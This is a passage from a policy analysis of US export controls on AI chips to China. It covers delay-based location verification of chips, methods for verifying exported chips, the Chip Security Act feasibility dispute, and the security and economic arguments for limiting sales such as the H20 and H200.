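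The limit for Shanghai is more than three times the true distance because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, though the cities are 7,500 km apart. Congestion and switching equipment add delay. In IAPS's data, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. A reply that slow gives a limit of 35,600 km, so it cannot rule out any location on Earth.

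Delays in a chip's reply can only make the chip look farther away than it is, so a quick reply is good evidence that it is nearby, but a slow one proves very little. A workable system needs landmarks close enough for an honest owner's chips to answer quickly, and someone to follow up when they don't. Near a border, the landmarks must be very close to the chips. Kaliningrad, Russia, is about 100 km from Gdansk, Poland, so a landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad as a chip's location only if the reply came within a millisecond.

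When several landmarks are used, the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap. This area is smallest when the landmarks lie in different directions from the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies two technical difficulties: turning each delay into a distance and combining the distances into one location. IAPS cites research that got the typical error below 10 km, but only with excellent landmark coverage.

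The calculation assumes that the reply comes from the chip being checked and that no message travels faster than light does in ordinary fibre. A well-funded opponent could attack either assumption, and IAPS concluded that even the best versions of the method would not always withstand such an opponent. Officials could instead base the calculation on the speed of light in a vacuum, which no message can exceed. But a chip that replied in 10 milliseconds could then be up to 1,500 km away, and IAPS's experiments suggested that a system using this speed might fail to verify more than half of the chips that were where they should be.

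The method also works only when the chip is switched on and connected, so it can't detect diversion while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship. For that stage, officials have used ordinary tracking devices. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden them in shipments they thought likely to be diverted.

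### What published tests have found

An early demonstration on Nvidia H100s used ordinary Google Cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. This suggests a location verification system would not need special buildings, but the article gives no accuracy figures.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used rented machines to measure how accurately reply times can verify a machine's location. They compared the reply times with the location the provider claimed and with false locations around the world.

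| Machine | Distant servers that gave usable times | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rented host in Bulgaria | 30 | Tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km; wrongly accepted Reykjavik |
| V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site; rejected all 11 false sites |
| B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the claimed site; rejected all 11 false sites |

The distance to the nearest server mattered more than the number of servers. One server got a reply from the B200 in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the chip within 79 km of that server, while the V100's nearest useful server narrowed its location only to within 298 km. Supporters of the Chip Security Act at the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, say the method locates a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). The B200 result supports that figure, but the V100 result shows that it depends on having a server nearby.

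A location check with an error of 270 km could still tell Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen. But Alpay and Alpay tested a handful of machines whose operators, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to hide anything. The results show that the physical principle works on real networks, though they provide much less evidence of how well the check would work against a smuggler who expects it.

Another test concerned how to identify a chip. The usual method relies on a secret key, which someone with physical possession of the chip might be able to extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) instead tried to recognise each chip by tiny differences left by manufacturing. They ran a short program ten times at each of two settings on each of 24 rented H200s. For each chip and setting, they stored eight runs as a reference and tried to match the other two. A single run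 identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs did so every time.

Those rates would need to improve for national use. If BIS checked 850,000 H200s once each at 98.8% accuracy, it would misidentify about 10,000 of them, and probably more, because similar chips are harder to tell apart in a larger collection. The program also took about 2.9 seconds to run, and a 1% variation in that time would be 29 milliseconds, equivalent to 2,900 km. Tee and Happel call for tests on more chips, at different temperatures, after transport and against deliberate attack.

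### What Nvidia's software does

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install themselves to monitor the condition of their chips across data centres. According to TechInformed, it estimates a chip's location from the time the chip takes to communicate with servers that Nvidia runs, and The Decoder reports that the estimate indicates which country the chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

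Optional software that reports where chips are can probably do little to stop smuggling, because a company that means to smuggle chips has no reason to install it. The software would be more useful if BIS made it a condition of a licence, because a chip that stopped reporting would then attract attention. It already helps an honest operator in Malaysia show that its chips are still there.

Nvidia would also be checking on its own customers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands several times. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether a chip that replies from Thailand belongs there.

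The system itself would be cheap. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that it would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The upper figure is roughly the price of 500 H200s. Changing the chips' built-in software would add less than $1 million. But these estimates leave out the cost of the investigators needed to follow up suspicious replies, and CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial".

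### Ten methods compared

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. A high effectiveness rating means that even a well-resourced group with state backing would find the method hard to evade. A medium rating means that a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and a low rating means that a moderately resourced company could.

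| Method | What it checks | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Location | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Location | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections with fixed cameras | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup |
| Live video walkthroughs | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
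| Random return requests | Location | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based checks | Location | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks | User | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of KYC checks | User | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Use | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
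| Audits of computing power supplied by cloud companies | Use | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

All three high ratings went to checks on location. The ratings are judgements rather than test results, and some look generous. The dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case suggest that even an on-site visit can fail. The rating for delay-based checks is also more optimistic than IAPS was in its own 2024 paper, where it expected motivated and sophisticated opponents to get round them.

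#### Finding the chips

A document check traces a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records. It works best for direct sales by American companies, but Nvidia's chips often pass through a distributor and then a small reseller. A seller is liable for a later diversion only if it knew the buyer intended one or ignored warning signs that the buyer did. Forged papers are also a familiar problem.

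During an on-site inspection, officials compare serial numbers with their records and confirm that the equipment works. But they need a list of what should be in the building. BIS's export filings show what companies have shipped over the years, not what a site holds today, and its general record-keeping rules don't require inventories, though validated end users must keep them.

Inspecting a site by video costs less than visiting it. Fixed cameras can watch a room continuously, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) cameras do with nuclear material, or staff can carry a camera around while an auditor tells them where to go. But the auditor has to trust that the video is real, and convincing fakes are now easy to make.

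In a random return request, BIS would name a chip by its serial number and give the owner a day or two to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would disturb a data centre very little. Operators already replace faulty chips, about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia processors. BIS would need staff who can recognise a substitute chip and a registry of owners, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

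Random sampling makes such checks powerful against large diversions. If a fraction q of an operator's chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

About 37% of the chips Megaspeed had imported were missing when Nvidia inspected its sites. If BIS had asked to check ten randomly chosen chips, it would have had a 99% chance of picking at least one that was missing. If 1% had been missing, BIS would have needed to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance of picking a missing one. Sampling is therefore much better at catching an operator that diverts a third of its stock than at catching many small buyers who each resell a few servers.

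It also matters whether inspections come as a surprise. In a short commentary, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill mentions "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice.

CSET agrees that physical inspections and delay-based checks are the most feasible methods, but ranks delay-based checks above video and mail-in inspections for robustness. Both reports recommend using the cheap, automatic delay-based checks widely and sending inspectors where the results look odd. Nuclear inspections show the risk of relying on declared sites alone. In the 1980s, the IAEA concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. Inspections of registered data centres would likewise miss chips that disappear before anyone installs them.

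#### Identifying the user

Exporters already ask customers for names, addresses and accounts. Enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks would also cover owners, directors, subsidiaries and the address where the chips will run, and compare them with American sanctions and export blacklists. Software can search company registers for hidden links, but it is limited by the data available and may find no links for a shell company set up last month.

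An exporter checks a buyer before the sale, so these checks can't show who is using the chips a year later. An auditor can confirm that the exporter did them properly, which makes it harder for the exporter to avoid learning inconvenient facts about the buyer. But if the buyer named a false owner and the exporter didn't notice, the auditor may not notice either.

A cloud company knows which account is using the chips it rents out. It may not know who is behind the account, and a customer can split its work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share warning signs with one another, as banks do to detect fraud.

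### Why use is harder to verify than location

Because no signal travels faster than light, an outsider can measure how long a chip takes to reply and calculate the farthest away it could be, without relying on the owner's word. There is no comparable outside measurement of what the chip is used for. A chip does much the same multiplications whether it is training a translation model or one that helps design weapons, and the difference lies in the data and in what people later do with the model.

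A cloud audit can measure how much a customer computes. The auditor multiplies four figures from the provider's records:

Operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 760 H100s for 90 days and uses 40% of their capacity. The chips perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2% of the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. An auditor can tell from this figure that the customer did not train a model above that threshold on these chips, but not what the customer used them for.

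The same logs would help enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access, because its threshold depends on quantity and the customer's identity, both of which a provider can usually document. The rule's exemption for recommender systems is much harder to check because it depends on what the software does.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that used signs such as power consumption and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. They did so in cloud systems whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads the training over several providers. Even a perfect classifier of this kind could not tell a civilian model from a military one, because it would only separate training from other computing.

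Meters on the chip could count operations without relying on the provider's records. The H100 already has performance counters, but its designers built them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari reports estimates that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. Even then, a meter would not reveal what the operations are for, and some of the most worrying uses may not need an unusual number of operations.

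Privacy protections make it harder to verify how chips are used. Nvidia's confidential computing feature, on which its location software is built, is designed to hide a customer's data and programs from whoever runs the machine. Hospitals and banks want that protection, but it means that even an honest cloud company may be unable to tell an inspector what its customers are doing.

This difference affects how many more chips a policy aimed only at diversion could allow. In Malaysia, the main fear is that chips will move to China, and location checks address that fairly well. If they worked at scale, BIS could approve many more sales to Malaysian companies, with cloud audits to cover remote use. A licensed H200 in Hangzhou, however, is already in its approved location. The remaining concern is whether the Chinese military uses the chip or models trained on it, and Avellar and Grunewald rate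 the methods for checking that medium or low. American inspectors would also need cooperation from the Chinese government, which has objected to tracking functions in chips. Better location checks would therefore help expand sales to third countries more than sales to China.

### The dispute over feasibility

On 3 March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group that includes Nvidia, said it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" such as those in the Chip Security Act. Its president, John Neuffer, added that costly and unproven features could damage trust in American chips abroad. In July 2025, the SIA had joined other industry groups in asking for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress passed a law.

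Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill who has worked as a physicist and designed chips, disagrees. In 2025 he told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the bill's technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

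Foster is promoting the bill, so his memory of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself. But the CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and the company has since built a product that performs them. It is therefore hard to defend the claim that tracking may be infeasible when the tracking is a basic check of which country a cooperative customer's chip is in.

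The word "untested" is more accurate. The published trials cover a few dozen chips at most, and none shows how a system would perform with millions of chips and determined smugglers. Supporters answer that it is unreasonable for the industry to block deployment and then complain that nobody has deployed the technology. That is a fair reply to a demand for proof on a global scale, but it doesn't show that the system would work on that scale. CSET suggests letting each company choose its own method for a trial period, after which BIS could require whichever worked best.

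The bill has also become easier to comply with. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed later in March 2026 allows on-site audits as a mechanism, so a data centre with no outside network connection could comply without tracking software. Six technology-tracking companies endorsed the bill in June, according to OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026). They may well know what is practical, but they would also gain customers from a mandate.

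Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which the system would verify before a chip could connect. Chips that did not work without a licence would be of little use to smugglers, whereas a location check only helps investigators decide where to look. The licence requirement would also be much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia has said it will not build and that the Chip Security Act expressly avoids requiring.

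## The security and economic arguments for each aim

Even if American officials could watch every chip in a Hangzhou data centre, they would still have to decide whether China should have that much computing power. Supporters of limiting sales think a lawful, civilian, fully monitored cluster there is already a danger. Opponents think it benefits the United States, because an American company earns money from it and Chinese programmers keep using American software.

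### The argument from total computing power

The case for limiting quantity begins with how AI improves. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to BIS, relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's performance rises with its size, its training data and the computing power used in training. Since 2010, developers have doubled the computing power used to train notable models about every six months.

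The argument also assumes that computing power adds up, so that enough H20s can do the work of banned H100s, and that a very capable model in China is dangerous no matter who trained it. If all these assumptions are true, checks on individual users miss most of the danger.

Anthropic cites Epoch AI's finding that since late 2021 American developers have increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese developers threefold. If both had started at the same level, the Americans would have been using about 4.6 times as much after three years ((5 ÷ 3)³ ≈ 4.6). But the Chinese slowdown began almost a year before the first chip rule, so the controls can't be its only cause.

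The best objection to limiting sales is that developers can make up for having fewer chips by using them more efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. This weakens the argument for limiting sales less than it seems to, because a developer with five times as many chips can adopt the same methods, especially when DeepSeek publishes them, and still be ahead.

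Better methods turn a permanent barrier into a delay. If they cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a developer with a fifth of its rival's chips would match the rival's present model in about a year and a half (log 5 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.5). The real gap may be shorter. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months and attributes it to both export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs.

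Supporters of a limit can accept that. In *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Smith and Burack (2025) write that the controls only had to prolong an American advantage during a critical period. The value of nine months depends on what happens in them. Anthropic expected the first country to have very powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, to gain a decisive advantage. Chatham House gives more weight to how quickly a country puts AI to use across its economy, so in its view a short lead in the best models matters much less.

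### The 2015 Xeon ban and military-civil fusion

Another argument for limiting sales to China as a whole is that nobody can keep chips sold to Chinese companies from reaching the Chinese armed forces. The standard example of this argument comes from CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the October 2022 rule.

In 2015, the Obama administration blocked Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. One of them was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which had built Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, with Intel chips. Intel's direct sales stopped, but shell companies bought the processors and passed them on. NUDT later built new leading supercomputers, which according to CSIS still used the latest banned Xeons.

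CSIS links the case for limiting sales to China's military-civil fusion. It says the Biden administration concluded in 2022 that it could enforce a ban on military use only by ending all sales of high-end AI chips to China.

The Xeon case is good evidence that a ban on a few named buyers fails if their suppliers can buy freely, but it is weaker evidence about monitored sales of AI chips. Intel sold Xeons in huge numbers, through distributors, for ordinary office servers. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and usually goes into a large data centre, where an inspector could count it. A licence that required inventories and surprise visits would be much stricter than the ban NUDT evaded, though Beijing would have to let the inspectors in.

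A country-wide ban did not end the use of shell companies either. After 2022, smugglers set them up in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore instead. The wider ban made evasion slower and more expensive, but the Xeon case alone gave reason to expect that some chips would still get through.

The Xeon case is also evidence about only one of the two dangers that people attribute to military-civil fusion. NUDT obtained physical chips through fronts, a form of diversion that perfect tracking would have exposed. The other danger is that the army uses models that civilian companies trained lawfully, which involves no diversion.

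Opponents of broad bans argue that the 2015 ban pushed China to design its own chips. NUDT had planned to upgrade Tianhe-2 with Intel accelerators, and when it couldn't buy them it designed its own. In 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's fastest with Chinese processors. The ban can explain NUDT's accelerators, but it can't explain TaihuLight, whose designers had started work on that family of processors years earlier.

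### Revenue, dependence and substitution

ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank, agrees that the United States should keep advanced AI technology from the Chinese military, but calls cutting American companies off from the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". The economic case against a full cutoff depends on what the sales revenue funds, how the sales affect Chinese developers' habits, and how Chinese chipmakers respond when the sales stop.

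#### Revenue for research

Sales to China help pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead, so a ban could weaken the industry it is meant to protect. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* warns that export controls could destabilise the American chip industry.

Nvidia's accounts so far give little support to the argument that losing sales in China reduces chipmakers' revenue, since its revenue kept growing while China's share of it fell. As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia can replace a lost sale in China with a sale to another customer. The argument would be stronger in a slump, and it may already be stronger for makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, which don't have as many other customers waiting to buy.

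#### Dependence on American software

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running many calculations in parallel. A company that leaves Nvidia must find its own solutions to many programming problems that CUDA already solves for free. CSIS cited an estimate that Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022, and argued that CUDA explained much of that share. If Chinese developers stay with CUDA, the argument goes, Huawei will struggle to attract them, and Washington will keep the power to cut them off.

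*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips had passed half of the home market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. So CUDA's hold is weakening in China but remains strongest in the work that matters most to the security argument. *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that Huawei wants its Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that when the Chinese company SenseTime released a model in November, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to it by the same day. But running a finished model on a new chip is much easier than training a large one there, and this model was small, judging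 by the "9B" in its name.

Beijing can prevent dependence on American chips by restricting imports, whatever Chinese programmers prefer. Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, that Beijing has reportedly made approval of some foreign chips conditional on purchases of Chinese ones, under a "70:30" ratio. They conclude that H200 sales would ease China's chip shortage in the short term but wouldn't keep Chinese companies on American chips, because the sales don't appear to have changed Beijing's plans to replace those chips.

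Tang and Tran also find a conflict between monitoring and dependence. Each new reporting duty or tracking function gives a Chinese buyer another reason to prefer a domestic chip. An administration that wants customers to depend on American chips therefore has a motive to monitor them lightly, which makes diversion easier.

#### Faster Chinese substitutes

CSIS set out the substitution argument in 2022. Chinese chip designers couldn't win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and they couldn't improve because they had too few customers. A ban gives them customers, and so the money to catch up. CSIS called this reasoning sound, but thought it showed only that a ban on chips alone would fail. The October 2022 rule also restricted design software, chip-making equipment and parts for that equipment, so that Chinese designers would gain customers but lack factories able to make their chips.

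CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* adds that Beijing had already announced that it intended to replace foreign suppliers in Made in China 2025, its 2015 industrial plan. But a government's plan doesn't determine what its companies want to buy. Alibaba and Tencent kept buying Nvidia's chips for years after 2015, and the American ban gave them a commercial reason to do what Beijing wanted.

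Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report, Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei concedes that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Analysts expect Chinese products to supply 90% of the home market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

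Output is a better measure than market share of whether the ban backfired, because market share rises when a competitor leaves even if Chinese factories make no more chips than before. The main obstacle to raising output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which money can't easily buy. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei ships HBM that it calls its own, but doesn't name the source. SemiAnalysis had identified HBM as Huawei's bottleneck in September 2025, so fourteen months of extra demand had not removed the bottleneck.

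An Asia Society essay rejects the claim that controls accelerated China's chip industry. Output figures support the essay's position for now, but they don't show what will happen by 2030. If a Chinese company learns to make the memory that AI chips need in volume, it could sell to all the customers Nvidia lost.

### What Chinese developers report

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called "the embargo on high-end chips" the company's main constraint. He said that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power of American ones to get the same results, and Anthropic quotes him as saying that less efficient use of data could raise the multiple to four. The multiple reflects methods as well as chips, and DeepSeek's later models suggest it was not fixed.

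The statements from November 2026 are more specific. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called the new restrictions "unfortunate" and said they would make the company's next model take longer to train (Ganglani, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, 2026). Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026). The companies may also have to cut their expansion plans, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (*Jensen Huang is back*, 2026).

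The two companies' warnings deserve more trust than a complaint to a newspaper, because a listed company suffers for telling investors that its growth will slow, although foreign restrictions are also a convenient excuse for a late product. The warnings came within days of the rule on renting chips abroad, which suggests that lawful access had mattered a great deal to both companies. They don't show how much of the expected slowdown was due to Washington's limits and how much to Beijing's, since China's government was holding back imports of the H200 at the same time.

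Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the restrictions reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. Their warnings therefore support both sides, over different time scales. An official who thinks the next two years will be decisive can accept that trade-off, while one who expects the rivalry to last several decades may not.

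### The H20: one chip, two descriptions

The dispute over the H20 in 2025 shows how much depends on which property of a chip one measures. The chip has far less TPP than the H100 but more memory bandwidth. TPP matters most for training a model. Bandwidth matters for running one, because the chip must read the model's weights from memory each time it produces a token, a word or piece of a word. For a single user, the limit is roughly

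tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

An H20 reads memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 57 tokens per second from a model that fills 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads at 3,350 gigabytes per second and can produce at most 48. If the model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, it needs about 140 billion operations per token, so the H20 uses under 3% of its 8-bit arithmetic capacity and would not have used the capacity that Nvidia disabled to satisfy the export rules.

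This explains the figure that opponents of the sales used most. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* says the chip produces 20% more tokens per second than the H100 at its peak, with 25% less delay between tokens at low batch sizes. A batch is the set of requests that a chip handles together. In a larger batch, the chip reads the weights once for many users, and arithmetic becomes the limit. On the same simple assumptions, the H100 overtakes the H20 at a batch of about 45 requests. Long conversations favour the H20 more, because the chip must also read each user's earlier text from memory. The H20 is therefore better than the H100 for some services and much worse for others.

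Opponents connected this to the argument from total computing power. IFP argued in April 2025 that running models had become part of improving them, because developers run models to generate training data and to let them practise on problems and learn from the results. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. Both sides had the H20's specifications right, but supporters of the sales cited its low TPP, which allowed Lutnick to call it Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

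They also disagreed about whether Huawei's chips could replace the H20. If so, a ban would cost Nvidia money and achieve little. IFP answered that Huawei's Ascend 910C ran models at about 60% of the H100's speed, and that Huawei had parts for only about a million of them. American regulations use a similar test for foreign availability, which requires a comparable product in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. The 910C came closer to being comparable than to being available in sufficient quantity.

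IFP's legal argument reveals the most about the purpose of the controls. A separate rule forbids supplying chips for a supercomputer in China, defined as a system with at least 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second) at 32-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed, and IFP calculated that they would fit in about 15,000 cubic feet. To comply, the three buyers would have had to divide their order among nearly 500 clusters. IFP also thought Tencent had probably broken the rule already, since training one of its models on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months. That evidence is suggestive at best, because Tencent mentioned H20s in instructions that covered only the final adjustment of the model.

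BIS classes the supercomputer rule as a control on end use, but it works as a limit on quantity. An online retailer that runs 3,000 H20s in one hall breaks the rule just as a weapons laboratory would, and perfect monitoring would only make the breach easier to prove. When the administration released the H20 three months later, officials had changed their view of what they wanted from the sale, although the chip's bandwidth and the definition of a supercomputer had not changed.

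### Positions that combine limits and checks

Some people support a cap as a cheap substitute for inspection, because it limits how many chips can be diverted through a country when officials can't check the buyers there. On this reasoning, the cap should rise as inspection improves, and several proposals include such increases.

Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, written while the Diffusion Rule was still due to take effect, makes the most detailed proposal. It proposed cutting the rule's exception for small orders from 1,700 H100s a year to 200 in countries with a high risk of diversion, including India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. A buyer there could still have had 1,700 if the chips carried a new security certificate. To qualify, a chip would need a tamper-resistant feature that either showed regularly that it hadn't been moved to a forbidden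 country or made it much less useful if it had.

The lower limit would have made smuggling more laborious, because someone who wanted 100,000 chips a year would have needed 500 front companies instead of 59. It would have added little to the cost. Burga notes that a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, so 500 of them might cost $2.5 million, a thousandth of the price of the chips. The benefit would have come from detection, because a seller or an investigator is more likely to notice 500 new customers than 59.

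Burga mainly aims to stop diversion, so he would let buyers with better security have more chips. He would not extend the offer to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the security features. Someone who excludes those countries for that reason alone should reconsider if the features proved unbreakable. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* is stricter. It would require location checks and also ban sales of advanced chips to any organisation based in China. The checks would enforce the ban, and passing them would not exempt a buyer from it.

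Anthropic proposed that a country with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the United States before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The agreement would require the country to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. This addresses a weakness of quotas for individual buyers, since only a government can police the traders on its territory.

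A cap isn't always an easy substitute for inspection, however. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted on limits for rented computing power pointed out that a customer might split one job among ten clusters. To catch this, a regulator would have to set the threshold ten times lower, and cloud companies would have to compare behaviour across many accounts, most of them belonging to researchers and businesses that had done nothing wrong.

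The remaining position is to use chip sales as leverage, allowing them in return for rare-earth magnets or some other concession. This is hard to reconcile with either security argument, because a chip that is dangerous in China stays dangerous after Beijing makes a concession. The United States also can't recover the chips it has sold if Beijing stops exporting magnets again next year. A defender could answer that Washington can still refuse the next shipment, and that access to critical minerals is a security interest too. Chatham House adds that this approach hurts allies, since Dutch, Taiwanese and Japanese suppliers can't plan around controls that Washington keeps changing.

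### Which disagreements are about facts

Evidence could settle many of these disputes. Within a few years it should be clear whether Chinese factories can make high-bandwidth memory in volume and whether developers who move to Ascend chips return to CUDA. Evidence could also show whether the Chinese military relies on models from civilian companies, though it may never become public.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Two officials could agree that H200 sales bring in $20 billion and shorten the American lead by four months, and still disagree about whether the sales are worthwhile. They could also disagree about whether a strong Chinese AI industry with no military customers would be a threat or just a competitor. Tang and Tran write that Washington has not decided whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or shape the conditions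 in which it develops. Until it does, officials can't agree on how to judge the delay to Tencent's model, which is a success if the aim is to slow China down but a failure if the aim is to keep Tencent as a customer.
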